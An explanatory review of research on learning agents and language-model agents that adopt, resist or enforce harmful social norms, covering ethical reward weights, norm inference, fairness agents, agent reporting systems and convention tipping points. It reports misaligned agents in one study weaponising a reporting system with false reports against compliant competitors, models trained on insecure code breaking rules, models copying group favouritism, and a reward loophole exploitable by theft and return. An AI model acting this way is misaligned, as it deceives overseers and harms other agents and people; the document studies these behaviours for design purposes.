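A designer who knows the agent's environment can calculate how much weight ethics needs. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, did this for a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to work. The agent can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit a passer-by, or lose time by taking it to a bin. It earns one reward for reaching its destination and a separate ethical reward, which is negative for hitting somebody and positive for using the bin. The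 researchers worked out which behaviours could be optimal at some weight:

| Behaviour | Own reward | Ethical reward | Optimal when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore ethics | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the passer-by | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from comparing the two most ethical behaviours. Using the bin is better when 0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w, so w must be above 7. An agent the researchers trained with a weight of 7.1 learned to use the bin. They also proved that a sufficient weight exists in any finite environment where fully ethical behaviour is possible.

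This guarantee covers only the rewards that went into the calculation. Suppose the agent joins a group that approves of leaving rubbish wherever it hits nobody, and this approval adds b to the value of the middle behaviour. The weight then has to exceed 7 + b/0.12. At a weight of 7.1, any b above 0.012 would make the agent stop using the bin. A designer could set the weight higher, but to choose a high enough weight would have to know how strongly future groups might reward the agent for conforming.

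Later work extends the method to several values at once. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated autonomous vehicle with three values: safety, comfort and achieving its own goal. The vehicle learned different behaviour depending on how the researchers ranked these values. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) instead developed an agent that learns several norms from demonstrations and whose weights can then be adjusted interactively to fit different preferences.

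### Putting fairness first

Under a strict order, the agent compares actions by fairness and uses the norm only to break ties. The newcomer would treat visitors equally at any φ. It would still wear dark shoes or drive on the usual side of the road, because the alternatives are equally fair.

But exact ties are rare. Suppose the institute's agents reserve machines in a fixed order so that no two claim the same one. If jumping the queue gave the worst-off visitor one extra second, the newcomer would do it every time, no matter how much confusion it caused everyone else. A strict order also has every fault of the standard ranked first. If that standard is maximin, an agent would never be the first to stop contributing to the wasteful common account.

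In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan built on the rubbish-game method to calculate the penalties that make an agent obey a ranked list of norms. A later paper, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), describes a drawback of such rankings. When every action carries some risk of breaking the top norm, an agent may ignore all its other norms and its own task to reduce that risk slightly. The paper's method therefore lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one, and agents using it did better overall in the arcade game Pac-Man.

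*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) reports a similar drawback. In its simulation, an agent must avoid pushing people off a bridge and must rescue anyone who falls into the water. An agent with strict priorities rushed to the rescue even when it had time to spare. An agent that used a weighted sum, with an ethical weight of 3.45, learned that it could continue its task until somebody fell in and still arrive in time.

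### Testing a norm before following it

With a gate, the agent counts the group's approval only if the norm passes a test. Suppose a norm at the institute passes if it leaves every user at least eight hours. The four-hour rule fails, so the newcomer compares ten jobs with eight and treats visitors equally. Raising φ makes no difference, because the agent no longer counts the approval that φ multiplies.

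The gate removes the reward for conforming but not the incentive to avoid punishment. If the other agents push the newcomer's requests to the back of the queue and it loses three jobs a day as a result, equal treatment is worth only seven jobs and the newcomer goes back to the four-hour rule. A gate also doesn't prevent exploitation that an agent would choose without any norm, such as keeping eight of ten points out of selfishness.

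A designer can close both gaps by testing actions instead of norms and forbidding any action that leaves somebody below the minimum. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping each value as a separate reward, partly because this makes such minimums possible. But if half the computers are broken, there may be no way to give everyone eight hours, and the agent then needs another rule for choosing among forbidden actions.

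*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running language-model agents over long periods, ranks considerations in 14 levels, with ethical ones at the top, legal, professional and safety ones below, and aesthetic ones at the bottom. Higher levels override lower ones. The system then applies a set of rules to classify an action as prohibited, constrained or acceptable.

A gate that tests norms before an agent adopts them can make it harder for agents to coordinate. Suppose eight agents each test a harmless convention, and each test wrongly rejects one harmless norm in ten. If their errors are independent, all eight accept the convention only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Copies of a single model would stay coordinated because they would make mostly the same errors, but they would also all accept the same harmful norms.

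### Making harmful norms harder to infer

An agent cannot follow a norm until it has worked out that the norm exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this by Bayesian reasoning. Each agent starts with a probability for every possible norm, called a prior, and updates it as it watches others act:

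P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) · P(norm)

An agent that walks past ripe apples on somebody else's land gives up a reward, which is more likely if a norm forbids taking them. The observer assumes that everyone follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests, so it can combine evidence from the whole group. It then subtracts an expected cost from its own reward R:

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν)

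The sum runs over the norms ν that an action would break, and C(ν) is the cost of breaking each one. C has much the same role as the norm weight φ, but it can differ from norm to norm. In the experiments, the agents simplified this by following the norms they thought sufficiently probable, or by drawing a set of norms at random according to their probabilities.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one learner among three experienced agents in a world of apple trees, private plots and a river that needed cleaning. The experienced agents followed five norms, and the learner considered 68 possible norms. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real norms with at least 95% confidence. Reinforcement-learning agents had needed millions of steps to learn norms from sanctions.

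But only 32% of the norms that the learner accepted were real. For example, it inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others always cleaned it before it got that dirty. Many of the other false norms overlapped with true ones. An agent that infers norms this readily could also discriminate where no norm required it, much as GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a nonexistent segregation rule in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

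Some norms also outlived the agents that brought them. In groups where new agents replaced old ones, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because they applied to particular roles and newcomers saw fewer examples of them. Every member can display a ban on serving outsiders all the time, so it might be among the easier norms to pass on.

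Three learners that started without any norms came to agree on some without punishing one another, but many of these were silly rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the built-in cost of breaking norms was probably responsible, and they note that such costs can also stabilise harmful norms.

Their learners began with the same low prior for every norm. A designer could instead give harmful norms a lower prior, but the effect would be modest. Suppose each observation is three times as likely if a norm exists as if it does not, and the agent follows norms of which it is 95% sure. A norm with a prior of 10% then needs five consistent observations, and one with a prior of 0.1% needs nine. In a group that discriminates every day, the lower prior would therefore delay the agent's adoption of the norm by only a few days.

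A prior of zero would stop the agent from ever inferring the norm, but then the agent could not predict that the group would punish it for serving a visitor, or warn the visitor. It might also attribute the group's behaviour to a norm that does not exist. It would be better to use the same model but let the agent infer harmful norms as readily as any others, with C set to zero for them. The agent would then know what its group expects but have no built-in motive to comply, so setting C to zero would act as a gate.

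Either approach requires somebody to decide which norms are harmful. A designer could sort 68 explicit rules by hand. For norms in ordinary language, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the priors, but the model might then assign a high prior to a norm because it was common in the training data, whether or not it was fair.

### RAWL·E and the worst-off agent

Woodgate and colleagues call their maximin agent RAWL·E, after Rawls. It has three parts:

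- The ethics module produces the self-directed sanction, F, which is +0.4 if an action raised the lowest well-being in the group, 0 if it made no difference and −0.4 if it lowered it.
- The interaction module is a neural network that chooses actions and learns to maximise r′ = r + F, where r is the reward from the game.
- The norms module records what the agent does as rules with a condition and an action. One such rule was to throw a berry to a neighbour with low well-being when one's own health is high and one has berries to spare. The module scores each rule by how often the agent uses it and how much reward it brings, with older rules counting for less, and it regularly discards the weakest. A rule enters a shared list of norms once 90% of the agents have it.

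The reward r′ does not depend on that shared list. RAWL·E agents detect norms but receive no reward for following them, so their objective does not yet combine fairness with norm-following.

Woodgate and colleagues tested groups of four agents that gathered berries on a grid. The agents could eat the berries or throw them to one another, and they died if their health ran out. In one scenario, some berries were visible only to tall agents and others only to short ones. In the other, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries. The researchers compared RAWL·E agents with ordinary learning agents over 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives the averages for the allotment scenario. Well-being measures how long an agent could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. Inequality is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same.

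| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Inequality in berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | Yes |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | No |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | Yes |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | No |
| Length of episode | 47.36 | 48.19 | Yes, but the effect was negligible |

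RAWL·E groups were clearly more equal, and their worst-off members had higher well-being. It is less clear whether those members ate more. Berries in an agent's bag count towards its well-being, so some of the improvement may have come from berries that agents had received but not yet eaten.

Besides the fairness term, the groups also differed in their rewards for berries. To keep RAWL·E agents from simply collecting more reward, the researchers gave them 0.8 for finding or eating a berry, while ordinary agents got 1.0. Both kinds got 0.5 for throwing one. An ordinary agent's immediate reward was therefore twice as large for eating a berry as for throwing it. With the fairness term, a RAWL·E agent got 0.9 for a throw that helped the worst-off agent, slightly more than it got for eating. If its reward for eating had still been 1.0, eating would have brought the larger immediate reward.

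With these numbers, a small reward for norm compliance might be enough to undo the effect. Suppose a group disapproves of sharing, and an agent receives a reward of φ for eating the berry instead of throwing it. If eating leaves the worst-off agent's position unchanged, eating is the better immediate choice whenever φ is above 0.1. Woodgate and colleagues describe F somewhat differently in their account of the experiments, where an agent also loses 0.4 for passing up a chance to help. Under that rule, φ would have to exceed 0.5.

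The difference between the two rules matters most for an agent that joins an unjust society. If F registers only changes, an agent that leaves the worst-off as it found them gets no penalty. The size of F is also fixed, so slight and severe harms get the same penalty. In a game where agents could take berries from one another, an agent could profit by taking three berries from the worst-off at once and returning them one at a time. It would lose 0.4 for the theft and then gain a total of 1.2 for the returns.

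In the experiment, the RAWL·E agents all had the same fairness term and developed their norms from scratch. Neither group had a norm-compliance reward, and no agent entered a society whose norm was already unjust. The results show that maximin can influence which norms a group develops, but they provide no evidence that a maximin agent would resist an unjust norm already in place.

A follow-up gives some reason to doubt maximin itself. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) ran another berry game with groups that followed different principles. The poorest member ended with an average of 2.09 berries in maximin groups and 2.06 in selfish ones, though the maximin groups gathered more in total (79.5 against 69.1). The poorest member had the most berries, 3.23, in groups that aimed for equality, but those groups had the smallest total.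 Agents that averaged the verdicts of several principles came close to the best on both measures, with 2.81 berries for the poorest member and 78.6 in total.

A weakness of averaging is that positive judgments under two principles can outweigh a negative judgment under a third. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention an alternative in which a negative judgment under any principle makes the whole sanction negative.

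### Moral rewards for language models

Designers can build similar terms into the training of a language model. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Gemma2-2b-it, on repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One of their moral rewards was utilitarian and depended on the two players' combined points. Another was deontological (based on duty) and penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. They also trained a version on both the deontological penalty and the model's own points.

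This last version is a weighted sum of self-interest and a norm. If defecting against a cooperator earns one extra point in a round, the penalty must exceed one point to deter it. Moral rewards also made a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned in earlier training, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

It is uncertain how far such training generalises. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game, and that the rewards depended on the model's actions and not its reasoning. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes from earlier studies that moral training can make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

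Tennant and colleagues chose the norm themselves, and it was a decent one that seldom conflicts with fairness. The same method could presumably train a model to defect against outsiders. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025), they discuss combining predefined moral rewards with reward models learned from data. If the learned part reflected a society's norms, a model trained on both would have a true hybrid objective, and its designers would have to decide how to settle conflicts between the two parts.

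### An experiment that would set norm against fairness

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on both a norm-compliance reward and a fairness term and then placed them in a group with an unfair norm. The closest is *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026). Its agents play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The agents learn from two rewards, one for their own payoff and one for fairness, and stronger pressure to be fair produces fairer divisions. But the paper treats fairness as the social norm, so following the norm cannot conflict with being fair.

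A direct test could adapt the allotment game. Seven agents with fixed programs would share berries with one another but never with blue agents, whose allotments grow the least, and they would penalise anyone who did. A learning agent would then join them with the reward

r′ = r + φ · N + λ · F

where N is the group's approval and F is the fairness term. The researchers would train newcomers with many combinations of φ and λ, and repeat the experiment with a strict order, a gate and a prior. They would record how often each newcomer fed blue agents, how often it penalised others for doing so, and how the worst-off agent fared.

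Three comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the group would enforce a silly rule, such as staying off the corner squares, to show whether agents that resist the harmful norm also fail to learn harmless ones. In the second, the group would disapprove of feeding blue agents but not penalise it, which would separate the effect of the reward for conforming from the effect of punishment. In the third, the group would share with blue agents, to show how much good the norm-compliance reward does when the norm is fair.

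Newcomers that use the weighted sum should switch from feeding blue agents to shunning them as φ rises, and a larger λ should only change the value of φ at which they switch. For newcomers with a gate, φ should make no difference as long as the test classifies the norm as harmful. Newcomers with a prior should start out fair and later follow the norm. The researchers could then replace the original seven agents one at a time with more newcomers, to see whether the norm survives after all the agents that started it are gone.

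The same idea would help explain Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour in Chen's points game, where it copied its group when the group favoured the other side but hardly at all when the group favoured its own. An experimenter could gradually strengthen the group's approval of favouritism. Opus's reluctance would resemble a fairness term in a sum if it eventually gave in, and a gate if it never did.

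## What can stop or reverse a harmful norm from outside the agent?

A gate controls only the agents that have one. At the research institute, the seven established agents would still give visitors four hours of computer time and delay the requests of a newcomer that refused to do the same. The institute could instead adopt a policy that visitors get as much computer time as staff. The policy would apply to all eight agents, and nobody would have to redesign their objectives. But it would work only if the agents gave it more weight than one another's approval.

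### Rules that override other rules

In Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's 2012 model of how groups coordinate punishment, self-interested people sustain a rule only if enough of them punish the same behaviour. A group therefore needs a classification institution, which labels behaviours as punishable or not. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), a research agenda based on this model, explains that the institution can be as informal as the group discussions in which hunter-gatherers mock and criticise wrongdoers. Larger groups disagree more about what deserves punishment, so they come to rely on a body that everyone can identify, such as a court or a legislature.

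Such a body can end a harmful norm without first changing anyone's mind about it. In the group of ten described earlier, complying costs each member 3, and each of the other nine fines a violator 1. Suppose a court orders members to stop imposing these fines. A member who stops complying with the norm saves 3 and loses 1 to each member who ignores the court, and so comes out ahead if no more than two of the nine ignore it. To stop complying, members only have to believe that at least seven of the others will obey the court.

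Hadfield and Weingast argue that people will rely on an institution in this way only if its rulings are clear, stable, general and neutral. When they are, a group can change its rules without falling into disorder. The agenda's example is that American businesses now have to serve customers of every race, which they did not always have to do. That change, however, took years of protest and litigation.

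The rule that overrides a local norm often comes from a wider group. In the United States, for example, religious groups set many of their own norms and may shun members who dress immodestly or have sex before marriage, but they may not physically abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination law.

For an agent with a norm-compliance reward, a higher-order rule changes whose approval counts. The newcomer at the institute finishes eight jobs a day if it gives visitors four hours and ten if it treats them equally, or seven if the other agents punish it with delays. If the newcomer takes its ratings from those agents, its scores are

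equal treatment: 7 − 0.5φ

four hours: 8 + 0.5φ

and it discriminates at any φ. If it takes its ratings from the institute's policy instead, the signs change:

equal treatment: 7 + 0.5φ

four hours: 8 − 0.5φ

The agent now treats visitors equally once φ exceeds 1. A high norm weight, which previously made the agent more likely to start discriminating, now helps it withstand punishment from the other agents.

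The policy has no effect if nobody acts on it. The agenda takes this point from the economist Kaushik Basu, who argues that a law does nothing if the police will not arrest, judges will not rule and officials ignore court orders. If the seven established agents ignore the policy and the institute does nothing about it, the newcomer will keep losing three jobs a day for obeying.

### Institutions that agents could consult

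People find out what their community accepts by reading the news, asking colleagues or hiring a lawyer. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day needs a faster way to find out. The agenda describes a hypothetical agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer based on price, quality and reliability. A local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The agent's instructions do not cover this, and the retailer cannot supervise every choice.

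The agenda proposes adapting three existing kinds of institution. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets a standard of behaviour, and revoke the certificate if it no longer does. Reputation networks like those of online marketplaces could record how each agent has behaved. Registries like those that help platforms recognise known images of child sexual abuse could let agents look up other material that a community has banned.

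The agenda also proposes a new kind of body, the Model Specification Institution, which would convene citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries to write down what their community expects of agents. Democratic procedures, not AI companies, would determine who takes part. The institution would publish examples for training agents and answer agents' questions while they work. It could put a hard case to a human jury, or predict what a jury would decide and regularly check such predictions against real verdicts. A retailers' association might set up one and adopt a rule that its members' agents ignore political pressure when choosing suppliers. A state might run another, which agents could ask whether a court order is valid.

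Agents would need both the normative competence Hadfield wants and normative compliance to use such institutions well. Compliance means following the community's rules even when nobody would notice a violation. The agenda measures it by "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond what full compliance would involve. Both competence and compliance take the community's rules as given, so if a community punishes people for serving outsiders, an agent with no sanction regret would never serve them.

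Agents would also have to help with enforcement, for example by refusing to do business with firms that flout the law. The argument is that people obey the law partly because others would stop dealing with them if they didn't, and this pressure would weaken if agents that never punish handled much of that business. This is a drawback of the cautious approach, in which an agent complies with a norm but declines to enforce it. The drawback is acceptable when the norm may be unjust, but much harder to justify when the norm is a democratically made law against discrimination.

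The agenda proposes Model Specification Institutions but reports no experiments with them, so it is unknown whether agents would consult them or whether predicted juries would agree with real ones on the disputes that matter most.

### What developers tell their models

For now, many of the higher-order rules for language-model agents come from the companies that train them. Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which tells Claude to follow a business's unusual instructions when they plausibly have a legitimate purpose, as an employee would. But Claude must refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against users, whatever the business instructs.

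OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command that puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then those of the user. The October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, also contains red lines for every deployment, ruling out uses such as crimes against humanity and the targeted or large-scale exclusion of people.

These documents are clearest about a business that orders a model to do something seriously wrong. The four-hour rule differs because no person ordered it, the harm is modest, and being a visitor is not usually a legally protected status. A model that joined the institute's agents would have to rely on its general sense of fairness, and Pattison and colleagues found that models often defer to a rule even after noticing what is wrong with it.

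A model may also fall short of its developer's document. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. In Chen's points game, two Claude models differed sharply in how readily they copied their group's favouritism.

### Agents that report one another

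A platform can also enforce rules on agents it did not train by letting them report violations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated environments. In the first, agents marketed products on social media and competed for users' votes. In the second, chatbots competed to give the answer users preferred. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake whose stock could collapse. The prompts contained rules adapted from real ones, including Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for fisheries.

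Half the agents in each simulation were meant to follow the rules, and the other half were misaligned. Some misaligned agents had instructions in their prompts to win at all costs. Others used a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. These agents broke the rules more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code.

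In the simplest system, any report immediately removed the reported agent, which earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The misaligned agents learned to use this against their competitors, although their training had not involved reporting. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they filed so many false reports that the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishing environment, the trained agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest, because an agent that overfishes leaves less for everybody, whereas in a market an agent benefits from removing any competitor.

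The researchers then tried four ways to make the system harder to abuse. The table gives their results for the agents trained on bad advice and code. A score of 1 means the system removes compliant agents and violators at the same rate, and a higher score means it is better at removing only violators.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system removes the reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
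| A small language model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| As above, but the system removes an agent that files a false report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count for more if the reporter has been reliable | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| As above, but each further false report costs more reliability | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing agents for one false report backfired among the chatbots, because compliant agents sometimes make honest mistakes. The last system in the table handles mistakes better because it tracks each agent's record. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, then

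reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k · (1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, an agent with ten confirmed reports and one rejected report has a reliability of 0.75. One with ten confirmed and ten rejected has about 0.07, whereas it would keep 0.52 if every false report counted the same as a true one. The system adds up the reliability of everyone who reports a given agent, and investigates only when the sum reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough, but it would take ten reports from agents with a reliability of 0.07.

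Across the three environments and four kinds of misaligned agent, the escalating penalty came first or second in 11 of 12 cases. But when prompts explicitly told the chatbots to weaponise reporting, it scored only 1.83, compared with 6.83 for removing false reporters. Ye and Steinhardt recommend the escalating penalty to designers who don't know what kind of abuse to expect. They tested no sanction milder than removal, although in Chen's game a public reprimand did a lot to repair trust.

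The system enforces whatever rules the designer puts in the prompts. If the institute installed it with the four-hour rule as the norm, a newcomer that gave visitors ten hours would be a violator, and accurate reports would get it removed. If the newcomer reported the other agents for giving visitors too little time, the checker would reject every report because the others had obeyed the rule. After five rejected reports, the newcomer's reliability would be 2/48, or about 0.04, and the system would practically ignore it, so the feature that protects compliant agents from liars would silence the one agent that objected. To prevent this, the institute would have to add its equal-treatment policy to the checker's prompt and specify that the policy overrides local rules.

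### How many dissenters it takes

Where no authority steps in, a norm can still collapse if enough members refuse to follow it regardless of the consequences to themselves. In the group of ten, an ordinary member gains by joining these dissenters only when fewer than three others still impose fines, so seven members must already have refused. If each fine were 0.5 instead of 1, four would be enough. An institution that cannot abolish a norm's sanctions can therefore still help dissenters by making the sanctions weaker.

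Among people, the number can be much smaller when the only penalty is failing to match a partner. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once everyone in a group used the same name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

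In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members were using it. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome.

The researchers explain the sudden change with a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in the rounds they remember, about the last twelve. When only the confederates use the new name, about one member in 215 will have met it in at least half of those rounds if confederates make up 15% of the group, and about one in 18 if they make up 25%. Each member who switches makes the others more likely to meet the new name. Below the threshold, too few members switch to keep this going, and they drift back to the old name.

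Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. In their model, a bias towards the established name only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to change it. But no participant punished another for using the new name, and nobody profited from the old one. A harmful norm often has enforcers or beneficiaries, so it probably takes more people to overturn.

### Tipping points among language models

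In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models, mostly in groups of 24. Agents met in random pairs and each chose a letter of the alphabet, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and did not know that it belonged to a group. All four models settled on shared conventions, three of them within about 15 rounds.

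The groups developed preferences that individual agents lacked at the start. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory, choosing between Q and M, chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is close to chance. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. The bias came from how agents responded to a mixed history. An agent that had played M and met Q, and then played Q and met M, chose M 85% of the time. In the mirror-image case, it chose Q 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, more agents matched on it, and the group converged. A developer who tested only single agents with no history would have found no bias.

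The researchers then added committed agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many it took to overturn an established convention.

| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

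Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. With Llama 3, one committed agent could move a group from Q to M, but moving it back took six. If the fairer of two norms were the easier one to displace, reformers would have to work much harder than people trying to undo the reform. These models are now old, and each figure comes from at most ten runs. But *Indirect tipping* (2026), by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, tested other models and found even larger differences. In one group, 3% committed agents were enough to cause a shift in one direction, while the reverse shift required more than 63%.

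Flint and colleagues also found that a group sometimes shifts more easily if it first adopts an intermediate convention. They suggest that defenders could use such a step to move a population from an undesirable norm to a safer one, but the group can get stuck at the intermediate convention. The same risk arises in a case they mention from Somalia, where research has examined whether an intermediate practice could help end a harmful form of female genital cutting.

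The dissenters' position in the network matters as well as their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that could interact only with their neighbours in a network. To save computing time, they used tables of how four language models respond to each possible history instead of running the models. In the network with the most uneven distribution of connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the norm was 3% if they were the best-connected agents, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they had the fewest connections. Reformers should therefore start with well-connected members, and anyone guarding a good norm should watch the same members most closely.

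Attackers can also use all of these findings. Centola and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese government has paid people to join online discussions anonymously and steer them towards national pride. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that people could exploit tipping points among AI agents for social control. The choice between Q and M affects nobody's welfare, so these experiments cannot show whether agents resist a harmful convention more than a harmless one. The experiments with favouritism and cheating suggest that many would not.

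Some agent designs would supply dissenters automatically. If a quarter of a population had gates that rejected a harmful norm, and the punishment for breaking it was mild, those agents might overturn the norm, as the confederates overturned a name. Nobody has tested this, and if the gates wrongly rejected a useful norm, the same agents would help to destroy it.

### If the outside authority is unjust

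A court, a legislature or an AI company can also be unjust. This is a more serious problem with agents than with people. An unjust government needs many people to carry out its orders, and some of them refuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's agenda describes this refusal as a safeguard. It gives the example of a government that tells private employers to fire anyone who opposes decrees that no legislature has endorsed. Challenging the order in court would be slow and expensive, so much depends on whether employers resist. If agents ran the personnel departments and took their rules directly from the government, there might be nobody to refuse the order.

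The agenda proposes that the people who live under a classification institution should control it through elections, juries and open procedures. Company documents do not meet that standard. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape", but OpenAI still decides what goes into the Model Spec. Democratic control also does less for people who cannot vote, and a majority can vote for a norm that exploits a minority. So the question of who should decide what is unjust comes up again at each higher level. Appeal, dissent, exit and review cannot settle that question, but they can make mistakes easier to correct.

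Ye and Steinhardt's experiments give some indirect support for appeals. Results improved in at least 11 of 12 cases when even a very small model checked reports before an agent was removed. That model checked only whether an agent had broken the rule, which would not help an agent that had broken an unjust rule. An appeal against the rule itself needs a body with the power to change it, such as the juries in the agenda.

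The agenda's goals also include agents that can deliberately contest a norm, and people who can tell this apart from a malfunction. Anthropic allows Claude to raise concerns or decline a task it finds unethical, but not to resist through deception or sabotage. This limit protects people when the agent's moral judgement is wrong, but makes the agent less effective when its judgement is right. Open dissent may also have little effect against official approval. In Vaid's experiments, honest teammates' warnings had little effect once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

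The historical argument for exit is that early rulers who could not force people to obey had to seek their consent, because people who disliked a decision could refuse to cooperate or leave. In the agenda, retailers would be free not to join the association's institution. Exit also worked in the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where members could leave a group that no longer protected them. But it protects only people who have somewhere else to go. If a company withdraws its agent from a discriminatory marketplace, the customers excluded from that marketplace gain nothing unless enough other companies withdraw too.

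Periodic review addresses a weakness of machines in particular, because an agent with a frozen classifier, like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, would keep punishing what its group punished years ago. Reviewers could set each norm to lapse on a given date unless its community renews it. They would have to ask people's views privately and publish the results, because people can misjudge what others want, as the men in Riyadh did. Reviews can also come too often. The group of ten escaped its norm because each member could predict that at least seven others would follow the court, which members could not do if the court kept changing its rulings.
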